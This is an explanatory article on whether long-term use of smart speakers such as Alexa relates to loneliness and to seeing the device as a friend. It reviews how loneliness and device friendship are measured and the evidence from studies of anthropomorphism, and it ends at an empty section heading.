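# Long-term voice assistant use, loneliness and seeing the device as a friend

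## What voice assistants, loneliness and one-sided friendship are

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests aloud; the best known are Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo, is a household loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant and sometimes a screen. The first smart speaker went on sale in November 2014. By the early 2020s more than 65% of US homes and about half of UK homes had one, according to figures that Griffin and Powell cite in *Alexa, what do you mean to me?* (2025), a review of research on the social side of these devices.

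People mostly use smart speakers for music, timers, weather forecasts and switching on lights. But some owners come to describe the device as company, and a few call it a friend. Griffin and Powell point out that even a small percentage of owners may be a large number of people, because so many households have a smart speaker. Some researchers hope that a talking device could ease loneliness, particularly among older people who live alone. Others worry that it could replace human company.

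### From wake word to spoken reply

The speaker checks the sound in the room for the acoustic pattern of a wake word, usually "Alexa", and by default sends no audio until it detects one, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. It then streams the recording to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if the first detection was a mistake, such as a response to the name "Alex". Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.

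Next the system has to work out what the user wants. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon built this step for the older Alexa. The software matches the sentence to an "intent", one of the actions developers have defined, and fills in the "slots", the details that action needs. In an example from Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills*, a user asks History Buff, an add-on program, what happened on June third. The intent is to look up historical events, and the date goes into a slot. A program finds the answer and returns it as text, text-to-speech software converts the text into Alexa's voice, and the speaker plays it.

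These replies depend on the software matching what the user says to sample phrasings supplied by developers, from which it can generalise to some degree. *Tips for Building an Alexa Skill with SLU in Mind* (Francis, 2020) advises developers to write out "what is", "what's" and "tell me" versions of the same request, and to provide too many samples rather than too few. When nothing matches, the user may get a stock apology. Someone who tells such a system about a bad day at work therefore gets a sensible reply only if a developer has prepared for such remarks.

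Most of the research on loneliness and smart speakers concerns the command-based assistant. It could hardly start a conversation, because the user had to say the wake word first, except for alarms and reminders, which the user had set. It could hardly sustain one either. The exchange ended once the system had carried out the action, and the next request normally needed the wake word again and carried over little from earlier ones. Alexa sometimes asked a question back, typically to get a missing detail, such as which star sign the user wanted a horoscope for. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), writing from inside Amazon in *Conversational AI*, described the first generation of assistants as focused on "short, task-oriented dialogs".

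Amazon ran a competition to improve Alexa's conversation. For the Alexa Prize, announced in 2016, university teams built programs designed only to chat, with the goal of a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation. US owners could try them by saying "Alexa, let's chat". Khatri, Pan and colleagues reported in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) that the median conversation in 2018 lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds, nearly double the figure from the start of that year's contest. Conversations with the winning programs lasted longer in the finals, where judges listened to a person whose task was to keep talking. They averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in 2017 and 9 minutes 59 seconds in 2018, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), which was about half the goal under favourable conditions. Ordinary Alexa wasn't designed to hold such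 conversations, so people who called an Echo a friend in those years are unlikely to have meant that it was good at conversation.

### Assistants that hold a conversation

A conversational assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. It composes each reply afresh, so it can respond to remarks that its developers did not foresee. Alexa+, Amazon's version, combines such models with components for particular jobs, such as controlling lights or booking tables. Users do not need to repeat the wake word, and Amazon (2026) says some conversations "span days" because the software keeps the context. Alexa+ can also speak without being asked, for instance to suggest leaving early when traffic is heavy. Amazon (2025) likens talking to it to "engaging with an insightful friend". This is marketing, but it shows that the company's ambitions now go far beyond timers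 and playlists.

In late 2026, Alexa+ is open to all customers in the United States and Canada and in early access in 11 more countries, including the UK, Germany, India and Japan. Amazon plans to add more than 10 others in 2027 (Amazon, 2026). In the United States, Amazon Prime members pay nothing extra for Alexa+, and others pay $19.99 a month for the full service. Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, is in early access in at least 20 countries, though its open-ended chat mode requires a paid subscription, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Google will shut down the older Google Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027, Schenck reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (2026). Echo devices that cannot run Alexa+ keep the original Alexa, so some homes will still have a command-based assistant.

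### Loneliness, isolation and one-sided bonds

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or worse relationships than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, whether or not one minds. Researchers could measure isolation by counting a person's visits and phone calls, but they learn about loneliness by asking the person, usually with a questionnaire.

Isolation and loneliness are separate conditions, and a smart speaker could affect either without affecting the other. A retired joiner who sees his daughter on Sundays, speaks to hardly anyone else all week and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely. If he starts using an Echo to phone old colleagues, he becomes less isolated, but his loneliness, already low, doesn't change. A student who shares a flat with four others but has nobody she would ring with bad news is lonely despite having people around her.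 If she finds the voice in her room comforting at night, she may feel less lonely without making any new friends.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and clouds. Smart speakers are designed to encourage it, with a name, a human-like voice and the occasional joke. Many owners call Alexa "she", and some say "thank you" to it even though they know they don't need to. This is weak evidence of attachment, since habits of speech could explain most of it. A user can call the device "she" for years without attributing any of the qualities of a friend to it. Perceived friendship is a stronger notion, defined as the degree to which a user does attribute those qualities to the device.

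A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure that cannot return it. Horton and Wohl described it in 1956 among television viewers who felt they knew the personalities on screen. Griffin and Powell extend the term to smart speakers, arguing that the assistant cannot start a conversation or express emotions, wants or thoughts as a person does. The term fits a little loosely, because a smart speaker usually answers its user and a newsreader never answers the viewer. Part of the argument is also weaker for newer assistants, since Alexa+ makes unprompted suggestions and, according to Amazon, adapts its tone to sound excited or empathetic. Relationships with these assistants are parasocial only because the assistant has no real feelings, which a user may find harder to notice than a speaker that never starts a conversation.

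### Three claims and the studies that can test them

Writing on this subject often runs together three claims:

- Loneliness leads people to treat the device as a friend.
- Using the device changes how lonely they are.
- Using the device changes how much contact they have with other people.

Any of these could be true without the others. A lonely man might grow fond of his Echo, feel just as lonely a year later and see his brother as often as he always did. Another might feel less lonely because the speaker fills his evenings, and stop going to the pub for the same reason. He would have both relief from loneliness and displacement, which means that time with a device replaces time with people. Contact with people could also increase, since many of these devices make calls. How well researchers can tell these possibilities apart depends mainly on when they took measurements and who decided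 which people got a device.

A cross-sectional survey questions each person once. If lonelier owners rate their speaker as more of a friend, loneliness may have drawn them to it, hours spent with the speaker may have reduced their time with people and made them lonelier, or living alone may have led to both the loneliness and the friendship. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The same problem applies to survey links between use and loneliness, or between use and human contact. Asking owners directly whether the speaker has made them less lonely helps less than one might expect, because they have to guess how they would have felt without it.

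In a longitudinal study, researchers measure the same people at two or more times, so they can see the order of events. They can check whether people who were lonelier at the start later came to see the device as more of a friend, and whether a rise in someone's use came before a fall in their loneliness or their outings. Comparing people with their own earlier selves also removes differences that stay constant, such as a sociable temperament. Changes during the study can still affect the results. For example, a bereavement in March could increase both loneliness and talking to Alexa by June. People who lose interest in the device may also drop out, and those who remain will then look more attached than owners in general.

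A pre-post study is a longitudinal study in which researchers take measurements before and after an intervention. In this case, they measure loneliness, give participants smart speakers, and measure loneliness again. They can then say with some confidence whether loneliness fell, but without a control group they cannot say that the speaker caused the fall. The season also changed, and participants may have enjoyed the research team's visits and phone calls. For the same reasons, researchers cannot attribute a change in participants' contact with other people to the speaker. Researchers can also test whether the people who were loneliest at the start are the most likely to see the device as a friend at the end. There is no earlier friendship rating to compare, because participants did not yet have the device. The result is therefore a correlation, although the loneliness came before the friendship.

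A randomised trial is the best design for finding out whether using a voice assistant changes loneliness or contact with people. Chance decides who receives the device, so the groups start out alike apart from luck, and bereavements, seasons and temperament should affect both about equally. A clear difference at the end therefore points to the device. What that difference means depends on what the other group gets. If they get nothing, it includes the pleasure of a present and the attention that came with it. If they get a radio or a tablet, the comparison gives a better idea of the effect of the talking. A trial is much less help with the claim that lonely people befriend the device, since researchers cannot ethically assign people to months of loneliness. Handing out speakers also doesn't test the effect of friendship with them. Some recipients will grow attached and others will leave the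 speaker in a cupboard, and comparing those two groups has all the problems of a survey.

### Regression to the mean and Cohen's d

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to score closer to average when measured again. It is a particular risk in this field because researchers who want to relieve loneliness recruit lonely people. A loneliness score reflects a person's usual state and what was happening that week. Many people selected for high scores were having a bad week, and their next measurement will probably fall in a more ordinary one.

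People chosen for a study because they are lonely tend to score lower when measured again, even if nothing is done for them. For example, a loneliness scale might have a population average of 40 and a correlation of 0.8 between scores at two times, with no change in the population as a whole. If a study admits only people who score 50 or more, and they average 55, their expected average at the second measurement is 40 + 0.8 × (55 − 40) = 52, a fall of 3 points without any intervention. A control group chosen by the same cut-off would also fall by about 3 points. Researchers need this comparison because only a larger fall among people given the speaker is evidence that the speaker helped.

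Studies use questionnaires with different ranges, so a 3-point change may be large in one and trivial in another. To compare them, researchers use a standardised effect size, most often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If people with a speaker have an average loneliness score of 42 at the end of a trial, people without one average 45, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a speaker would be less lonely than about 62% of those without one. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these rough labels do not show whether anyone would notice the difference in daily life.

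The 3-point fall in the uncontrolled study would also give d = 0.3 if the researchers divided it by the population's standard deviation of 10. Dividing by the standard deviation of their own recruits' starting scores would give a larger d, because a cut-off at 50 leaves a narrow band of scores. If the population's scores are normally distributed, the recruits' standard deviation would be about 4.5 and d would be roughly 0.7.

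## How loneliness and friendship with a device are measured

Researchers can measure loneliness with several questionnaires that have been tested on thousands of people, but they have no comparable questionnaire for friendship with a device. Most adapt scales written for human friends, television personalities or video games by putting the words "voice assistant" into the items. Some also count how often users do things like say "good morning" to the device.

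### Loneliness questionnaires

The most common loneliness questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022) collected about 2,300 reports that used one of eight leading questionnaires, and 64% of them used this one. In the full version, respondents rate 20 items, such as how often they lack companionship, feel left out or have people to turn to, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Nine items describe good relationships, so researchers reverse those answers before adding up the total. Totals can range from 20 to 80, with higher totals meaning more loneliness.

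None of the items contains the word "lonely". Researchers call such scales indirect, and their advantage is that respondents do not have to admit to being lonely, according to the systematic review *Does unemployment lead to greater levels of loneliness?*. The disadvantage is that some items measure something close to loneliness instead. Maes and colleagues judged that two of the 20 items, on being outgoing and on being unhappy about being withdrawn, don't measure loneliness at all. For example, a shy man with two close friends and no wish for more would get a higher loneliness score for not being outgoing.

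Many studies use a shorter version with eight items, but two common ones contain different items. A Chinese version described in *Health and wellbeing outcomes associated with loneliness for people with disability* keeps the item about being outgoing. The version printed in *The impact of loneliness and social adaptation on depressive symptoms* leaves it out and has one about feeling in tune with other people.

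The answer options vary too. In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021), older people with an Amazon Echo rated how far they agreed with eight items from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answers. *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants* (Yan, Johnson and Jones, 2024) describes eight items answered from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

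Both papers describe their scoring in ways that seem inconsistent. Yan and colleagues say they divided each person's total by 20. Eight answers of at most 5 total no more than 40, so the highest possible score would be 2.0, but they report an average starting score of 2.20. They probably divided by eight, or else used all 20 items. Jones and colleagues list "I am no longer close to anyone" as a reverse-scored item, although agreeing with it already indicates loneliness. If they did reverse it, lonelier people got lower scores on that item. These may only be mistakes in the write-up, but they make it risky to compare the scores with those from other studies using the UCLA scale.

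Hughes and colleagues cut the 20-item scale to three items in 2004 for use in large surveys. Respondents say whether they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) or "often" (3). Totals run from 3 to 9. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden during COVID-19 pandemic*, for example, counts people who score 6 or more as lonely. Scores on the three items correlate at 0.82 with scores on all 20, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*. Many papers call this version the "UCLA 3-item" scale, as did the UK's Office for National Statistics until August 2025, when it added a notice to *Measuring loneliness* (2018) that this is not the scale's official name.

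The companionship item does not specify human company, which creates a problem particular to research on devices. An owner who counts Alexa as a companion could score as less lonely after a month with an Echo even if her relationships with other people had not changed. It is hard to tell from the total score whether she is actually less lonely or now reads the question differently.

The main alternative is the De Jong Gierveld scale, developed in the Netherlands with 11 items. *A 6-item scale for overall, emotional, and social loneliness* shortened it to six and tested the result on survey data from 9,448 people. It defines emotional loneliness as missing an intimate relationship and social loneliness as missing a wider network. The three emotional items cover a general sense of emptiness, missing having people around and often feeling rejected. The three social items cover having plenty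 of people to lean on, many people to count on completely and enough people to feel close to. Respondents answer "yes", "more or less" or "no". An emotional item scores one point for "yes" or "more or less", and a social item scores one point for "no" or "more or less". Totals run from 0 to 6, with up to 3 points for each type of loneliness.

The six-item version's division into emotional and social loneliness is less certain than the names suggest. All three emotional items are worded negatively and all three social items positively, so the two parts may differ partly because people answer negative and positive statements differently. When Maes and colleagues sorted the items by their own definitions, the labels were nearly reversed. They classed the three social items (having people to lean on, trust and feel close to) as emotional loneliness, and two of the emotional items (feeling rejected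 and missing people) as social loneliness. They judged that the third emotional item, a sense of emptiness, was not loneliness. Findings that hold for only one of the two parts therefore need careful interpretation.

Some surveys ask people directly how often they feel lonely. The Government Analysis Function's *Loneliness harmonised standard*, which covers UK government surveys, offers the answers "often or always", "some of the time", "occasionally", "hardly ever" and "never". The question is clear, but respondents have to be willing to say they are lonely. Using British survey data, the Health Foundation's *The missing lonely* counted 9% of people as lonely from the direct question and 13% from the three indirect items. Reluctance to use the word "lonely" could explain the gap, but so could the choice of cut-offs. The ONS describes using both kinds of measure as the "gold standard".

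### One respondent, two scores

Suppose Joan, who is 78, sings in a choir and gets on well with her neighbours, but her house has felt empty since her husband died. She might answer two of the short scales as follows.

| Item, in brief | Joan's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **Three-item scale (3 to 9)** | | |
| Lacks companionship | Some of the time | 2 |
| Feels left out | Hardly ever | 1 |
| Feels isolated | Hardly ever | 1 |
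| **Total** | | **4** |
| **Six-item De Jong Gierveld scale (0 to 6)** | | |
| General sense of emptiness | Yes | 1 |
| Misses having people around | More or less | 1 |
| Often feels rejected | No | 0 |
| Plenty of people to lean on | More or less | 1 |
| Many people to count on completely | More or less | 1 |
| Enough people to feel close to | More or less | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

On the three-item scale, Joan is one point above the minimum and well below the cut-off of 6. On the De Jong Gierveld scale, she is one point below the maximum, but four of her five points come from answering "more or less". If she had answered "yes" to the last three items, she would have scored 2. Maes and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned this way of scoring. The scoring matters for studies of change because a slight shift in Joan's mood could look like a large fall in loneliness on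 the De Jong Gierveld scale without changing her score on the three-item scale.

Most people's scores on the two scales agree more closely than Joan's. Maes and colleagues pooled three results and found a correlation of 0.78 between the UCLA scale and the 11-item De Jong Gierveld scale. The scales therefore share about 60% of their variance, so a fair number of people could still, like Joan, get scores that disagree. Both scales may also miss part of her loneliness. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales*, which used answers from 350 older adults, found that both mostly measured social loneliness, whereas a third questionnaire also picked up loneliness in family and romantic relationships. This conflicts with how Maes and colleagues classified the De Jong Gierveld items, so it is not settled what kind of loneliness that scale measures.

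### Cronbach's alpha

Papers that use these scales nearly always report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely people's answers to the items of a scale go together. For a scale with k items, the formula is:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha rises towards 1. Researchers usually treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable.

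If three items each have a variance of 0.5 and every pair correlates at 0.46, the item variances add up to 1.5 and the variance of the total is 1.5 + 6 × 0.46 × 0.5 = 2.88. Alpha is then 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 1.5 ÷ 2.88) = 0.72, the usual figure for the three-item loneliness scale. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can have a higher alpha than a short one even if its items correlate less strongly. Twenty items that correlate at only 0.25 have an alpha of 0.87, the average that Maes and colleagues cite for the UCLA scale.

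A high alpha does not show that a scale measures loneliness, because twenty questions about shyness would also have a high alpha. It also does not show that the items measure a single thing. In *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers, the full UCLA scale had an alpha of 0.89, although one of its three parts had an alpha of only 0.52.

Alpha is calculated from a particular set of answers, so it can change when the same items are given to other people. *Estimating the prevalence of social and emotional loneliness across the adult lifespan* reports that published tests of the six-item De Jong Gierveld scale gave alphas between 0.70 and 0.76, but *Loneliness of Older Immigrant Groups in Canada* reports 0.64. In the study by Jones and colleagues, alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.67 in four weeks among the same 16 people.

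A scale used to study change needs two further properties, which alpha does not measure. First, its scores should be stable when little has happened. Maes and colleagues found that UCLA scores taken up to a month apart correlate at 0.83 on average, but they found no comparable studies of the De Jong Gierveld scale. Second, its items should relate to loneliness in the same way on both occasions, which psychologists call invariance over time. If people come to read "companionship" differently between the two measurements, for example, a change in score may not be a change in loneliness. The De Jong Gierveld scale has the better record on invariance. It passed tests over two weeks, a year and nine years, while the UCLA scale failed a two-week test in a Canadian sample.

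### Asking users about friendship

The most direct method is to ask users what the device is to them. In *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior*, Wienrich and colleagues (2023) gave smart speakers to students and used most of the questionnaires described below. Users rated how well each of five roles from earlier research described their assistant, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The roles were information source, entertainment provider, administrative assistant, companion and friend.

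The alpha for the five ratings was 0.052, which implies an average correlation between them of about 0.01. Wienrich and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the questionnaire. The low alpha is a good reason not to add the ratings together, though there was little reason to add them anyway, since someone who finds Alexa useful for facts need not also find it a good companion. The more serious problem is that "friend" is a single item. Alpha can't measure how reliable one item is, and they report no other check.

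For a fuller picture they turned to Sharabany's Intimate Friendship Scale, a questionnaire about friendship between people. It has 32 items, which their users answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), in eight subscales:

- frankness and spontaneity (alpha 0.83)
- sensitivity and knowing (0.80)
- attachment (0.81)
- exclusiveness (0.76)
- giving and sharing (0.76)
- imposition, meaning readiness to ask the friend for favours (0.70)
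- common activities (0.63)
- trust and loyalty (0.67)

The researchers reworded the items for voice assistants. Some ended up too far from the original, and the analysis left out the imposition and common activities subscales, along with six items from four others. The resulting friendship measure doesn't cover doing things together or asking for favours. Favours are difficult to include partly because almost everything a voice assistant does is a favour, so asking for one doesn't indicate closeness.

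The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale is a single question answered with pictures. Respondents see pairs of circles representing themselves and the other party, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping, and choose the pair that best shows the relationship. Wienrich and colleagues report an alpha of 0.93 for the scale. Alpha requires at least two items, so they may have calculated it across repeated measurements. In that case, it would show that people gave similar answers each time, rather than that different items agreed with each other.

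Other scales measure reactions that might accompany friendship. The parasocial interaction questionnaire has 14 parts of four items each, answered from 1 to 5. Researchers group the parts into thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards the figure. Alphas for the parts ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. One part measures antipathy, so a high score for feelings can reflect dislike as well as fondness.

Wienrich and colleagues measured empathy with six items adapted from a questionnaire about video games, such as feeling connected to the assistant, answered from 0 to 4 (alpha 0.86). They measured anthropomorphism with six pairs of opposite adjectives, such as artificial and natural (alpha 0.85). Social presence, the sense that another person is in the room, had an alpha of 0.73, but the accompanying items on liking the assistant reached only 0.52. The paper gives the answer range for this last questionnaire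 as −3 to +3 but reports an average of 3.46 on one part of it, so the researchers must have renumbered the answers, probably from 1 to 7.

Ki, Cho and Lee (2020), in *Can an Intelligent Personal Assistant (IPA) be Your Friend?*, drew on research on audiences who feel friendship for media figures. They measured, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether users feel they can reveal honest feelings to Alexa and whether they feel they can turn to it when they need support. These measures come closer to what people want from a friend than general trust does, although they leave out affection. Ki and colleagues also measured what they call social isolation, but one of their sample items is about often feeling alone and friendless, so it is a measure of loneliness.

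Griffin and Powell list the Alexa Companionship Measure among the instruments in a 2023 study by Blocker, Kadylak and Rogers, who adapted it from an older questionnaire and gave it to seven people aged 61 to 79. That is enough people to find out whether the questions make sense to older users, but far too few to test a scale.

### What users say to the device

Amazon and Google store the time and transcript of each request. With the user's consent, researchers can search these logs for signs that someone treats the device socially. This method doesn't rely on users' memory or willingness to admit attachment.

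Jones and colleagues found 901 remarks that seemed to treat Alexa as a person in eight weeks of logs from 16 older people. They sorted these into greetings ("Good morning"), comments and questions addressed to "you", polite requests, and reactions to something Alexa had said. Two coders classified about a fifth of the remarks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

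Wienrich and colleagues had 22,436 entries from 48 complete logs, too many to read one by one, so they wrote keyword lists and used software to sort the requests into 45 functions. They added exceptions as they went. For instance, "Is it already bright outside?" contains a word typical of lamp commands but is not about lamps. They searched separately for greetings, apologies, the word "you" and similar signs, because people can be polite while setting an alarm. A second coder checked a tenth of the data, and agreement between coders was 0.95 (kappa). The researchers also counted the words in each command, because people may speak in fuller sentences to something they regard as a friend.

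High kappas show that coders can agree on what counts as a greeting, but not that greetings indicate friendship. Some of the remarks that Jones and colleagues counted have simpler explanations. "Alexa, what can you do for me?" is what anyone might say to find out how a new machine works, and it is hard to ask that in English without saying "you". "Alexa, that's enough" is a way to make it stop. Participants also had to use the device at least five times a day for the first four weeks, so a "good morning" may sometimes have been an easy way to reach the quota. It is harder to explain in these ways why one participant apologised to Alexa for ignoring it and one left it "in charge of the cat".

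The amount of use is even weaker evidence. Yan and colleagues counted the words each person spoke to Alexa, excluding anything marked in the log as not understood or not meant for the device. They also added up the time each person spent with it, but do not explain how they calculated this. An hour of music after a four-word request could count as an hour of interaction or as a few seconds, and neither figure would be much evidence about whether the device provided company.

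### Do friendship questionnaires reveal what users deny?

Wienrich and colleagues call the role ratings an explicit measure and the friendship scale an implicit one, because the scale's items never ask whether the assistant is a friend. Student participants rejected the role of friend, with an average rating of 1.20 out of 7, but scored higher on the friendship scale. The researchers conclude that users see assistants as friends "far more than they admit or are aware of".

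Psychologists usually reserve "implicit" for measures that don't rely on what people say about themselves, such as how fast they sort words into categories. The friendship scale is self-report. A student who agrees with a statement about trusting her assistant is giving a considered opinion, and she could have denied it as easily as she denied that the assistant was her friend. "Indirect" would be a better word, in the same sense that the UCLA scale is indirect. An indirect scale can avoid an embarrassing word, but it can't show that people are unaware of what they feel.

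A respondent who thinks of the assistant as a tool can still give honest answers that raise her friendship score. She may trust it to wake her at seven. She may feel free to say anything in front of it, as she might with a diary, because nobody is there to judge her. She might also miss it if the researchers took it away, as people miss a dishwasher.

The numbers do not show much hidden friendship either. Even the more attached of the researchers' two groups of students averaged 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, below the midpoint of 3.5. On balance they disagreed with the statements, though less firmly than the other group. This average can't usefully be compared with the 1.20 out of 7, which comes from a single blunt item, because it combines many items, some of them easy to agree with. A passenger might give similar answers about a regular taxi driver who is reliable and pleasant to talk to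 but not a friend. The results from the circles, which avoid the word "friend" entirely, also fit the claim poorly, since the more attached group averaged 1.58, close to completely separate.

Wienrich and colleagues reasonably reply that people respond socially to machines while denying that they do. Ki and colleagues describe well-known experiments in which people rated a computer they had used more kindly when that computer asked for the ratings, as if to spare its feelings, though they knew it had none. Griffin and Powell add that owners may play down their attachment in interviews to avoid looking foolish. An owner's "no" to the friend question is therefore not conclusive.

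This reply supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper. The experiments showed people being polite, which they also are to waiters and strangers. They also compared behaviour between two conditions, which a single questionnaire does not do. And some users appear to have mixed feelings that they can describe openly. In six of the studies that Griffin and Powell reviewed, users felt a social presence while insisting that it was artificial. One said "I know that's a machine" and then that it felt as if somebody was there. This person could truthfully reject the word "friend" and still agree with an item about social presence.

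Wienrich and colleagues report no comparison between the voice assistant and an ordinary device, such as a phone or alarm clock. It would be fairly easy to have the same people rate one of these on the same reworded items. If an alarm clock scored nearly as high as the assistant, the scale would mostly be measuring reliance on a useful object. The case for something like friendship would be much stronger if the assistant scored well above the clock, particularly on attachment and frankness.

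### Validation and comparison across studies

Of the device scales, those used by Ki and colleagues have had the most thorough statistical check. In their survey of 335 American Alexa users, the items correlated strongly with the concepts they were meant to measure (0.80 to 0.96). The concepts were also distinct from one another. For example, revealing feelings to Alexa was related to feeling supported by it, but they were not the same thing. These results show that the questionnaire has a sensible structure, but because every measure came from the same survey, they don't show that people with high scores behave towards Alexa as they would towards a friend.

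The evidence for the adapted Sharabany scale is weaker. Besides reporting the alphas, Wienrich and colleagues found that their two groups of students differed on the friendship subscales. But a computer program had formed the groups from those same subscales to make them differ, so the test was almost certain to find a difference. The logs provide better evidence, showing a modest link between friendship scores and how students spoke to the device. The group with higher scores greeted it and said goodbye to it more often. It is unknown whether a friendship score means the same thing after several months as in the first weeks, when users are still finding out what the device can do.

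Raw scores are rarely comparable between studies. Wienrich and colleagues used the six De Jong Gierveld items but had students answer them on a scale from 1 to 7. This keeps more detail than counting "more or less" as lonely, but the results cannot be compared with totals from 0 to 6. *Long-Term Effects on Loneliness of a Computer-Tailored Intervention for Older Adults* uses the same items with answers from 1 to 10. Standardised effect sizes such as Cohen's d remove the difference in units but not differences in content. For loneliness this is tolerable, because the main questionnaires correlate well.

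Researchers have no shared scale for friendship with a device. Griffin and Powell found no consensus on measures among the 30 studies they reviewed. Semi-structured interviews and online questionnaires were the most common methods, and few of the interview studies reported their questions. Griffin and Powell propose a spectrum of relationships that runs from assistant through "quasi-other", companion and friend to lover, but nobody has yet turned it into a questionnaire. If one study finds that a third of users have befriended their speaker and another finds almost none, the difference may come from how they asked the question. Comparisons within a study, such as whether lonelier participants gave higher friendship ratings, are safer because everyone answered the same items.

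## Whether loneliness leads people to treat the device as a friend

Loneliness could lead someone to befriend a smart speaker in several steps. The voice triggers habits she learned with people, so she answers it politely. Because she misses company, she pays more attention to whatever seems human about it. She begins to feel that it has a personality, talks to it more, and eventually thinks of it as a friend. Two psychological theories cover the early steps, but most of the evidence for them comes from research on alarm clocks, pets and robots. The largest study found little sign that lonely people see more human qualities in objects.

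### Social habits and the wish for company

According to the "computers are social actors" account, which Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s, people apply social rules to a computer out of habit when it behaves enough like a person, even if they don't believe it has feelings. In the best-known example, people are polite when a computer asks them to rate it. Horstmann and Boußard (2024), in *How do Lonely, Young Adults Perceive Interactive Technologies With Varying Human-Likeness?*, name three conditions for such reactions: the technology responds to the user, uses natural language and fills a social role. An Echo meets all three. Griffin and Powell add that a smart speaker seems to be the source of what it says, whereas a phone only carries someone else's words.

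This explains why an owner might thank Alexa while knowing there is no need to, but not why a lonely owner would do so more than anyone else, since nearly everybody has learned the same habits.

The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007), predicts that people who lack connection with other humans may create a substitute by treating something else as human. The wish for connection is one of three factors the theory uses to explain why people see human qualities in some things and not others. Another is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of other things, especially when something like a human voice brings it to mind. The remaining factor is the wish to understand and predict what is going on. For example, someone whose lamp goes off for no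 obvious reason might explain it by saying that Alexa is in a mood. Guingrich and Graziano apply similar reasoning to chatbots in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

Lonely people may also need less evidence to see something as alive. *The Lonely Can't Tell Other People From Dolls* (Bennett, 2014) describes an experiment by Powers and colleagues on telling real faces from artificial ones. Lonelier participants had a lower threshold for judging a face to be alive.

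Users can see human qualities in a device without considering it a friend. Someone might decide that Alexa has a personality and find it irritating, for example. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* (Cao, Hu and Xu, 2022) reports a survey of 551 smart speaker users in China, most of them under 35. Users who attributed more of a mind to the assistant also felt closer to it, but the survey doesn't show whether lonely users were the ones who felt this closeness.

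Loneliness could also make people less likely to treat the device as a friend. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) notes that lonely people tend to be alert to social threats and to distrust and withdraw from others face to face. They may warm to a speaker less than other people do if that wariness extends to machines, or more if they see the speaker as safe because it can't reject them. Ki and colleagues found both possibilities plausible, so they did not predict a direction before their survey.

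### The original experiments

The main evidence for the third factor comes from three studies that Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) reported in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*. In the first, 20 people completed a loneliness questionnaire, read about four gadgets and rated how far each had human qualities. Lonelier people gave higher ratings.

In the second study, the researchers tried to make people feel lonely. Participants filled in a long personality questionnaire. The researchers then told half of them, supposedly based on their answers, that they would end up lonely, and told the other half that they would not. Among people who already believed in God, those told they would end up lonely reported stronger belief in supernatural agents and events, such as ghosts and miracles.

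Bad news of any kind might have had that effect, so the third study compared loneliness with fear. Participants watched a film clip and tried to empathise with the main character. According to Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*, the clips came from *Cast Away*, about a man stranded on an island; *The Silence of the Lambs*, a thriller; and *Major League*, a baseball comedy. Participants then chose, from a list of 14 traits, the three that best described a pet they knew. Those who had watched *Cast Away* chose more human traits than the other two groups and reported stronger supernatural beliefs. Those who had watched the thriller saw more faces in ambiguous drawings, so fear seemed to have a different effect.

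The pet result is the closest of these to friendship. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) gives "thoughtful", "considerate" and "sympathetic" as examples of the traits that disconnected people ascribe to pets, which are qualities people look for in a friend. Unlike an alarm clock, though, a dog responds to its owner's moods. The two studies that manipulated loneliness measured religious belief and views of pets. Only the first study involved gadgets, and it was correlational, with 20 participants. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and the true value could then be anywhere from about 0 to 0.74.

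### Replications with more people

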